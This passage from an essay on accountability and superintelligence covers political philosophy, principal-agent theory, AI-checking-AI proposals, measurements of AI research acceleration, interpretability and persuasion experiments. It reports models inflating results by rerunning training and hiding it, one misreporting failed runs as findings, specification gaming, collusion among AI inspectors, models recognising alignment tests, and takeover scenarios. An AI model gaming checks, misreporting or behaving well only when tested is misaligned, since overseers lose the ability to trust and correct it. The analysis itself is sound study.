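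This probably goes too far, because some ideas are very hard to find but fairly easy to explain afterwards. A system could therefore be much better than people at devising policies and still be able to justify many of them, though nobody knows how many. Rost acknowledges that if the problem turned out to be opacity after all, better tools for inspecting AI systems could solve it, and the failure on legitimacy would no longer be structural.

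### Three checks that need the same skill

Central banks show how accountability can survive when an agent is moderately more capable than its overseers. Politicians have an incentive to stimulate the economy now even if it causes inflation later, so many democracies let independent experts set interest rates. Rost treats Bovens's three parts of accountability as separate checks on these experts: the bank's published minutes, its leaders' testimony to the legislature, and the politicians' power over appointments.

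Each check can make up for weakness in another. If the minutes are vague, a committee can question the governor, and if the governor is evasive, the government can appoint someone else when the term ends. But these checks work because legislators, with help from staff economists, can tell whether the bank is doing its job. They know the inflation target, can see whether the bank has met it, and have some idea of how to recognize a poor excuse.

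If a superintelligence took over a job as hard as coordinating many countries' response to a financial crisis, its overseers might not be able to interpret its records, even if it published all of them. It could explain its decisions at hearings, but they couldn't tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one. They might still have the legal power to replace it, but they wouldn't know whether it had caused a bad year or whether another system would have done better. Publication, hearings and the power of replacement would all fail as checks because they depend on the overseers' ability to judge performance.

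Checks can catch far more abuses when they fail independently than when they fail together. Suppose there are three checks, and each misses 30 per cent of abuses. If a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, all three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent, of abuses, so 27 out of 1,000 escape. If the checks always fail together, 300 escape. Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each misses 30 per cent in both cases. Adding a fourth check of the same quality would reduce the 27 to about 8, but 300 would still escape if it always failed with the others.

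Checks that share even some blind spots are much weaker than fully independent ones. Suppose the overseers cannot understand 100 of the 1,000 abuses, so all three checks miss them. If each check still misses 300 in total, it misses 200 of the other 900, or two ninths. If those misses are independent across the checks, the total number of abuses that escape is 100 + 900 × (2/9)³, or about 110. That is about four times as many as with fully independent checks, even though the overseers can understand nine abuses out of ten.

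These calculations assume that any one check can stop an abuse. Sometimes all of them have to work, because parliament can't question or dismiss anybody over something it never hears about. If all three checks are needed and each fails independently 30 per cent of the time, about 66 per cent of abuses escape (1 − 0.7³). Central banks mostly avoid this problem because the public can observe inflation whatever the bank discloses. An independent source of information may therefore be more useful than another committee.

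Rost classifies the accountability failure as one that better technology might fix, because tools that made the system's reasoning understandable would restore all three checks. He adds that this classification may understate the problem of all three failing together.

### Experts, bosses and masters

Long before AI, philosophers argued about whether those who know best should rule. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, calls the proposal *guardianship*, after the Guardians in Plato's *Republic*, who know what is good for everyone and devote themselves to it. Its defenders often compare governing to practicing medicine or piloting a ship. Dahl replies that experts should advise but not rule, just as a patient may take a doctor's advice without letting the doctor decide whether the treatment goes ahead. He adds that governments enforce their decisions, if necessary with prison.

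Dahl also objects that governing involves choices between good things, such as a wilderness and miners' jobs, and that no science settles how much of one to give up for the other. People who agree on the aim often disagree about the means, and no group has the expert knowledge to decide the matter. He adds that rulers who start out wise and decent are likely to abuse their power within a few years or generations. Somebody would also have to choose the first Guardians and find a way to remove bad ones.

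A superintelligence would weaken some of these objections. It might know far more than any human group about the best means, and Rost thinks the deeper case against guardianship would then have to succeed on its own. Dahl's evidence about corruption comes from human rulers, and a machine has no relatives to favor. It could still want power for the reasons Bostrom gives, though, and its human owners would be as corruptible as anyone. Even perfect knowledge of the effects of closing a mine would not settle how much the miners' jobs matter. People would also still need a way to remove a bad Guardian, which becomes harder as the Guardian becomes more capable.

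Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, disputes Dahl's starting point, objecting that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, and questions universal suffrage on that basis. If this argument favours the most capable citizens, it favours a superintelligence far more strongly. A defence of democracy that still holds once superintelligence exists would therefore have to accept that the superintelligence knows better than citizens do.

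The philosopher David Estlund defends democracy by denying that knowledge gives anyone the right to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of his work, sets out the argument for expert rule in steps. Political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule. Democrats have often denied that there are true answers or that so few people know them. Estlund instead rejects the step from knowing to ruling, which he calls the *expert/boss fallacy*. In a debate in Cato Unbound (2006), he wrote, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His opponent, Bryan Caplan, trusted economists' judgement on policy. Estlund answered that reasonable citizens could doubt it, which is enough to show that the economists' expertise can't justify ruling everyone.

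Estlund thinks the question can be answered. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that bosses can be legitimate and that majorities boss people too. A superintelligence with a brilliant record might persuade nearly everyone that it knew best, which would remove one source of reasonable doubt. But people could still reasonably doubt its aims, even if they accepted that it was cleverer than any human.

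Joseph Raz's theory is the most favourable of the older theories to a superintelligent ruler. Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. For example, a driver who already has good reason to avoid floodwater can be justified in obeying a flood warning without knowing any hydrology, because the warnings have been reliable. As Rost reads Raz, people can therefore judge an authority by its track record without understanding how it thinks.

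People must still be able to judge the authority's record. Placani (2021) stresses that Raz's service conception requires people to be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, and doubts that this is achievable in practice. Rost thinks a wide gap in ability would make it even harder, but regards the service conception as the most promising route to legitimate AI authority.

Philip Pettit's objection would apply even to a ruler with a perfect record. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. The opposite is *domination*, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does. In the Prospect interview *Just freedom*, Pettit traces the word to the Roman *dominus*, the master who ruled over women, children and slaves. A slave with a kind master may do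 as they please, but only because the master allows it. Pettit argues in *Freedom as Antipower* that if freedom meant only that nobody interfered, it would be compatible with a benign dictatorship.

By this standard, people would be unfree under a superintelligence that could override them, however well it treated them. The standard may seem too strict, since a large enough crowd of neighbours could overpower anyone, and few people feel like slaves because of it. Republicans such as Pettit rely on institutions to control that kind of power. If an official were domineering, they would tighten the official's mandate or appoint someone else. Rost points out that this remedy has nothing to act on if the domination comes from the ability gap itself. The remedy can still work if a few owners use an obedient system to dominate others, because a state can break up a company or take its machines away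 as long as the state is stronger. The theory fits gradual displacement less well, because there may be no master in that case.

### Specialists whom nobody understands

Most people couldn't judge a surgeon's technique or an engineer's calculations, yet societies hold surgeons and engineers to account reasonably well. Economists call such relationships *principal-agent problems*, in which a principal, such as a patient or a shareholder, relies on an agent who usually knows more and may want something different. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers this theory and the law of agency to be robust frameworks for many problems that arise when AI systems carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, add that unequal information does no harm by itself, because an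 agent will report truthfully if its incentives fully match those of the principal.

In a blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses this literature to argue against the fear of superintelligence. Agents who can hide what they know and do may earn *agency rents*, which are whatever they get beyond what they would earn under perfect supervision. Research has found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide more, when results are noisier, and when they can coordinate more easily. It hasn't found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents already, and the rents in those models are typically modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom, and suspects that the child would do better with more capable ones.

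Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched for principal-agent models that fit the AI case. After consulting specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Nearly all models also assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, so the agent can't do something catastrophic that nobody had thought of. Hanson replied in the comments that people can call any theory's assumptions unproven, and that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show it.

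He has a point about the burden of argument, but standard models also assume courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong says in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. The young monarch's ministers have rivals, and their soldiers may refuse to follow them. Without those constraints, it is much less obvious that the child should want the cleverest ministers available. Carlier and Davidson think the better comparison may be with leaders whose own guards killed them.

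Carlier and Davidson allow that competition could keep rents low, because copying an AI system is much easier than training another surgeon. But even modest rents could matter if AI systems accumulated them and gradually gained more influence over the future than people had. People might then get richer every year while their share of influence shrank, which resembles the gradual version of the worry.

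Human specialists behave well partly because they can lose their income, licence or liberty. An AI system may have none of these. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, considers a driverless car that the law treats as a person. Its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Chesterman would rather keep people liable, with traceable code, strict duties of oversight and money set aside for damages. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, is more pessimistic and argues that autonomous AI is becoming a kind of power that doesn't fit legal categories or respond to sanctions.

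Chesterman's view seems more convincing for present systems. Courts can control a program without punishing it by treating its errors as those of the person or company using it, much as a writing error in a contract binds whoever signed it. This also helps against owners who use AI to escape accountability, but only while courts can identify the owners and enforce judgments against them. It would do little against a system that had escaped its owners' control entirely.

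### Judging by results

A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still ask how many of the surgeon's patients survived. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line even if nobody understands it. If results are enough to judge an adviser by, voters could keep a superintelligent adviser that delivered good results and dismiss it if it didn't, as Raz's theory of authority seems to allow.

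This works well for some tasks and badly for others. Hanson's post quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who compares persuading a voter named Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test different messages and see which work, but someone trying to help him decide can't rely on trial and error, because nobody can quickly measure whether his vote led to the kind of society he wants. Christiano fears that AI will widen this gap. Companies, for example, would keep getting better at producing profit, even where it came from manipulating customers.

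Carlier and Davidson report that Ben Garfinkel doubted this because life has generally improved since the industrial revolution, even as people have used more such measures and pursued them harder. That record is encouraging, but throughout it people could still notice when a measure had gone wrong and change it. Rost doubts that they could do so under a superintelligence. It would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened otherwise, and it could influence the figures by which people judged it. It might even be the only one able to tell whether those figures still reflected what people cared about, in which case people would have to ask it to assess itself.

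Even an honest track record may not reveal the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose an adviser has made 50 major decisions without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 6 per cent per decision, the chance of this would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5 per cent. The record is therefore reasonable evidence that the risk is below 6 per cent, but it can't rule out 3 per cent, which would produce a clean record more than a fifth of the time. Few governments would knowingly accept a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe each time they took advice. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but a system that behaved well only until it could safely behave badly would have a perfect record until then.

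Results are a good check on officials where they come quickly and often and are hard to fake. Rost suggests that any superintelligent official might have to be limited to such areas. That would keep it out of much of what governments do, including most decisions about war.

### Machines that check other machines

People may not need to close the ability gap themselves, because other AI systems could do the checking. Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) proposes dividing a large task among many AI systems. Some would compete to propose plans and criticise one another's proposals, and others would advise the people who choose between the plans. Specialised systems would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while others monitored budgets and compliance and reported to people. Drexler thinks this arrangement could reach superintelligent performance without any single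 superintelligent agent.

It would also largely follow Dahl's advice, since the machines supply expertise and people make the decisions. In online comments, Drexler says that people need to understand the proposal but not necessarily the process that produced it. An unreadable exchange between two machines would be acceptable if it ended in a plan with concrete steps and a clear explanation that survives criticism. This is a direct reply to Rost, who expects that people won't be able to understand the justifications themselves.

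Drexler argues that collusion among the machines, the obvious worry, is fragile under conditions that designers can create. Collusion is harder among many systems than among a few, and when the systems have different histories and opposed objectives. Designers can also limit which systems communicate and avoid giving them a long series of decisions in which to build up cooperation. Collusion is hardest when a single defector can ruin it, as an honest auditor can ruin a fraud. Drexler expects developers to want most of these features anyway, because varied critics give better answers.

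However, good design can't remove every weakness that AI inspectors have in common. Three inspectors that each miss 30 per cent of the flaws in a proposal will together miss 2.7 per cent if their errors are independent, but 30 per cent if they all miss the same flaws. Inspectors built from the same model, or trained on much the same data, could make the same errors without any intent to deceive. Drexler himself lists similarity among the conditions that help collusion. AI systems may also be able to collude without explicit communication, as pricing programs in experiments have learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

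A critic in the same online discussion observed that people have tried combining diverse, competing and flawed systems in many settings, and that this often doesn't work. Drexler answered that the outcome depends heavily on capabilities, and that his proposal assumes potentially superintelligent systems. He is probably right that collusion isn't inevitable. Experiments would have to show whether designers could make it rare enough, but the most important systems to test don't exist yet.

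Drexler accepts that well-behaved machines wouldn't be enough for safety, since the people who deploy them may be incompetent or malicious. A company could own the systems that propose, criticise and advise, and choose which warnings outsiders heard. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and across countries, to have access to the best AI, along with tools for advice and collective decisions that people could start using early. A parliament or newspaper could then run its own inspectors. But people would still have to read the reports and choose what to do. In a company or an army under pressure, they would be the slowest part of the process, and their colleagues would have an obvious reason to automate them too.

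## Tests of how capable AI systems are and how far people can inspect them

Legislatures can oversee a central bank because the gap in ability between them and the bank is moderate and they can see enough of what it does. Researchers can partly measure whether both conditions hold for AI by testing what AI systems can do, estimating how fast that is changing, and examining the networks from the inside. No system they have tested so far is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so the results concern how wide the gap already is in particular kinds of work and how quickly it is growing.

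### How fast one company's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an agreed way to score the result.

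Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies'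 are. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. The evaluators are confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. They also report that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers see early signs of this ability.

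Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers' own work. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation, which multiply, so their growth rates add. Suppose algorithms normally contribute a rate *a* and computation a rate *c*. If computation keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve *k* times as fast to double the total rate, where *ka* + *c* = 2(*a* + *c*), so *k* = 2 + *c*/*a*. That is 2.5 if computation contributes half as much as algorithms, and 3 if it contributes equally. Cotra arrives at the same range and widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

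Better algorithms require computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In Cotra's simple model, if the two inputs matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. To make progress *k* times as fast, researchers would then have to work *k*² times as fast, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

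Squaring makes this figure very sensitive to the overall speed-up. If algorithms and computation contribute equally, researchers would need to work only about 2.6 times as fast for an overall speed-up of 1.3, but 25 times as fast for a speed-up of 3. The self-reports favor the model, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

An experiment can avoid relying on their judgement. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain over working without AI may be larger, because the comparison group also used AI. The pilot tested only one, well-specified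 task.

### What the public could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. The removed material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

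The published figures depend partly on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Scores from Anthropic's internal models make that hard to believe. Outsiders could not have learned this from the products on sale.

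Anthropic also told the public less than it told its evaluators. In August 2026, its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version, where it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low but allowed that the true factor might exceed two. The evaluators calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.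 It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

This is a mild case of opacity, since Anthropic invited the evaluators in and disclosure would fix the problem. It is still direct evidence for the assumption that overseers may not see what is happening, because ordinary commercial secrecy, without any deception by an AI, stopped the public from checking how fast the gap was growing. The evaluators also need companies' permission to do this work, and Bot Mutiny reports that they acknowledged criticising redactions could affect their future access.

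### Inventing a method and doing a day's work

Progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to work that requires first deciding what is worth doing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this in two studies.

In the first test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI models a strong existing method for training a language model and asked them to invent a better one. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

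On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs and kept the better results, although they had acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. Training results vary by chance, so the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will, on average, score about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true mean. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. A research manager who read only the write-ups would have thought that both projects had succeeded.

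Newer models were probably trained on data that described the human technique, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the technique and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The comparison is slightly biased against the models. The study included the human technique because it had worked, and most human researchers starting from scratch with the same budget would presumably not have invented anything as good. One technique is also a small sample. The misleading write-ups may matter more for accountability than the scores, since they meant that people had to check every result themselves.

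The second study tested AI models on Epoch's own work. In October, the group gave six models eleven realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, with 100 per cent meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

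The criteria the models met may have been the easy ones, so the 65 per cent figure doesn't mean they did 65 per cent of the job. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A supervisor would have had to notice the mistake, which might have taken nearly as long as running the experiment.

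In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including new ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a problem for any plan to have AI systems mark one another.

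The tasks in Epoch's tests are still vulnerable to automation. Epoch removed a simple chart-drawing task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates its own chart drawing. If testers keep dropping tasks that models have mastered, average scores will understate progress.

### Why checkable tasks run ahead

Although Fable 5 failed to invent a training method, it beat the best existing solution to a narrower machine-learning problem. The goal in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* was to train an image-recognition network to 94 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. Each attempt is very short, and attempts can be compared by measuring their time and accuracy.

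Reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, depends on such scores. A model tries a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a thousand attempts provide ten good examples at almost no cost. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this works poorly when success is vague or slow to appear, as when someone chooses a new research direction. It might take a year to find out whether the choice was good, and people might disagree even then.

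Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 2 per cent of its attempts and makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and an automatic checker will find it. Without a way to tell which answers are right, picking one at random succeeds only 2 per cent of the time. This difference in checking is part of the reason AI systems can prove theorems that mathematicians could not, yet still produce cluttered graphs.

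The training-method study falls between these extremes. It scored the models' work, but each experiment was expensive and the results were noisy, so the models got little feedback and could raise their scores by luck. Rapid progress probably requires a check that is cheap, quick and hard to game.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds longer and more open-ended tasks to a well-known chart of AI progress, which rates tasks by how long they take people. On the original chart, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

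The ability gap will therefore probably open first where results come quickly and are hard to dispute. Someone trying to break into a computer knows whether it worked, and a trader knows the day's profit, but a diplomat may wait decades to learn whether a treaty was wise. Bostrom's takeover scenario relies heavily on long-term strategy, which is hard to train without quick, clear results, so the lag in that skill is somewhat reassuring. It is less reassuring about a small group with an AI system that is excellent at hacking. Gradual displacement could happen without any gap in judgement, as long as firms are content with cheap, adequate work.

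### What forecasters and researchers expected

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast these limits would recede. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

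Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached 100 billion in July. Even Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94 per cent by September. Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were also too low. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

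This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that some ability is decades away. It is weaker evidence that the next forecast will also be too low. A single period of faster-than-expected progress can make nearly every forecast too low, so a hundred such misses are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. FrontierMath also tests the kind of checkable task on which AI has improved fastest, so people who badly underestimated progress on it may have been about right on when an AI system could run a ministry.

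AI researchers' forecasts of the more distant future depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. When the question was about every *occupation* instead of every task, the corresponding date was 2116.

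Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year difference therefore can't reflect a coherent view. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of puzzles and computer work, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers. The survey's questions about catastrophe had a similar problem. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median rose to 10 per cent, even though that is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome.

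The answers also predate most of the progress that surprised Todd's forecasters. They show that many specialists take loss of control seriously, but they are close to useless for predicting when the ability gap will become dangerous.

### What researchers can read inside a network

A wide gap would be less worrying if people could see how a system reached its decisions. *Interpretability* research tries to find this out by examining the numbers inside a network. A *neuron* in a language model is a small calculation that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to produce a number called its *activation*. To study a neuron, researchers can run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that produce the strongest activations. If nearly all of them are about missed deadlines, the neuron probably has something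 to do with that topic.

Nick Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable as they are. For years the standard view was that they mostly are not, because networks handle more concepts than they have neurons and so mix unrelated ones in the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained extra networks to separate the concepts. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. A neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts might have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

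In a related result, researchers at Anthropic found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron may still mean different things on different occasions, which makes it harder to interpret, but this is much easier to deal with than a mixture of meanings. If both results hold for larger models, some of what looked incomprehensible in AI systems was only opaque, and Rost's most pessimistic conclusions would need revising.

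Explaining a model's decision is harder than explaining a single neuron, because the decision depends on a great many neurons working in sequence. Someone could know what each neuron does and still not know why the model refused a loan. Suppose, for illustration, that a decision depended on just 20 neurons and each had a 90 per cent chance of being clear. If those chances were independent, all 20 would be clear in only about 12 per cent of cases (0.9²⁰). A neuron may also be doing something other than its main job when the model makes the decision.

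Finding that a concept is active doesn't show what the model is using it for. A neuron for fraud could be active because the model is detecting fraud, planning it or summarising a crime novel. Researchers can change the activation, and if the answer changes, they know the neuron mattered in that case. They would still have to work out how it combined with the rest of the model. People also supply the labels, so if a superintelligence used a concept that no person had, researchers might give its neuron the nearest human label and not notice their mistake.

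Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what frontier models do.

### Models that suspect a test

When people can't read a system's reasons, they have to judge it by its behaviour, and most of the behaviour they can study closely occurs in tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for misaligned aims. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

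Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would behave badly in real use. A good model always passes their test, and a bad one that doesn't recognise the test fails it 80 per cent of the time. If a bad model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is bad to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9), or about 2 per cent. But if a bad model suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, and behaves well whenever it does, it will pass almost 97 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the inspectors' estimate only to 9.7 per cent. Running the same test again wouldn't help much, because the model would probably suspect that one too.

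The model's suspicion that it was being tested doesn't prove deceit. It was right, and noticing a test is a sign of intelligence. The suspicion also doesn't show that the model acted any differently. A model that suspected tests just as often in ordinary use would presumably behave the same way there, so its test results would carry over. Test results stop being a reliable guide to ordinary use when a model can tell the two situations apart and treats them differently. Inspectors usually don't know whether a model does this, which makes good results harder to interpret, though bad results remain informative.

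### From present systems to a superintelligence

Epoch's staff can mark an AI system's research plan because they write research plans themselves. Once a system scores 100 per cent, though, the test can't distinguish a system slightly better than the staff from one far beyond them. Automatic checkers can go further with mathematical proofs, but no such checker exists for a foreign policy. Tests could therefore show that an AI system had surpassed people without showing by how much.

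Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessment at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the underlying scores come mostly from tasks with clear answers. Inferring from them that a system could outmanoeuvre governments requires the further assumption that judgement and long-term strategy improve at the same rate. The staff-work scores suggest that judgement is improving too, but two rounds a month apart can't establish a trend.

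Behaviour is even harder to extrapolate, because a system might behave well only while it had no realistic chance of taking control, and nobody can safely test a system that would probably succeed if it tried.

Inspection tools are easier to test. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim, give it to a team that doesn't know the aim, and see whether the team finds it. A team that failed on a present-day model could hardly expect to do better on a superintelligence. Success would be encouraging, but it would only show that the team can find the kinds of aims people thought to plant.

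## Controlled experiments on persuasion

Social manipulation is one of Bostrom's six superpowers, and persuasion is the part researchers can test most easily. Persuasion matters for accountability because voters, jurors, shareholders and inspectors all act on what they believe. Its results also come quickly, so developers could train models to persuade in much the same way they train them to write code.

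### Measuring a change of mind

In the standard experiment, a volunteer reads a political statement, for example that the government should build more nuclear power stations, and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. The volunteer then discusses the statement by text with a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and rates their agreement again. A randomly chosen control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 61 in the first group and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The effect of the persuasion is then 10 percentage points. Without the control group it would look like 11, because answers can drift when people are asked the same question twice.

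An average change of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved. The average also doesn't show how long the change lasts or whether anyone would act on it, so some studies measure those separately.

### What made chatbots more persuasive

The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. People who only read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted their views by 6.1 points, and those who talked with it shifted theirs by about 3 points more.

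The researchers varied several features of the chatbots to see how much each one added.

| What they varied | How | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Choice of replies | A second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade most | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for leading commercial ones |
| Imitation | Further training on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.3, which could be chance |
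| Prompt | An instruction to give facts and evidence, compared with one simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personal data | Information about the person's opinions and, in some versions, their age, gender and politics | 0.4 |

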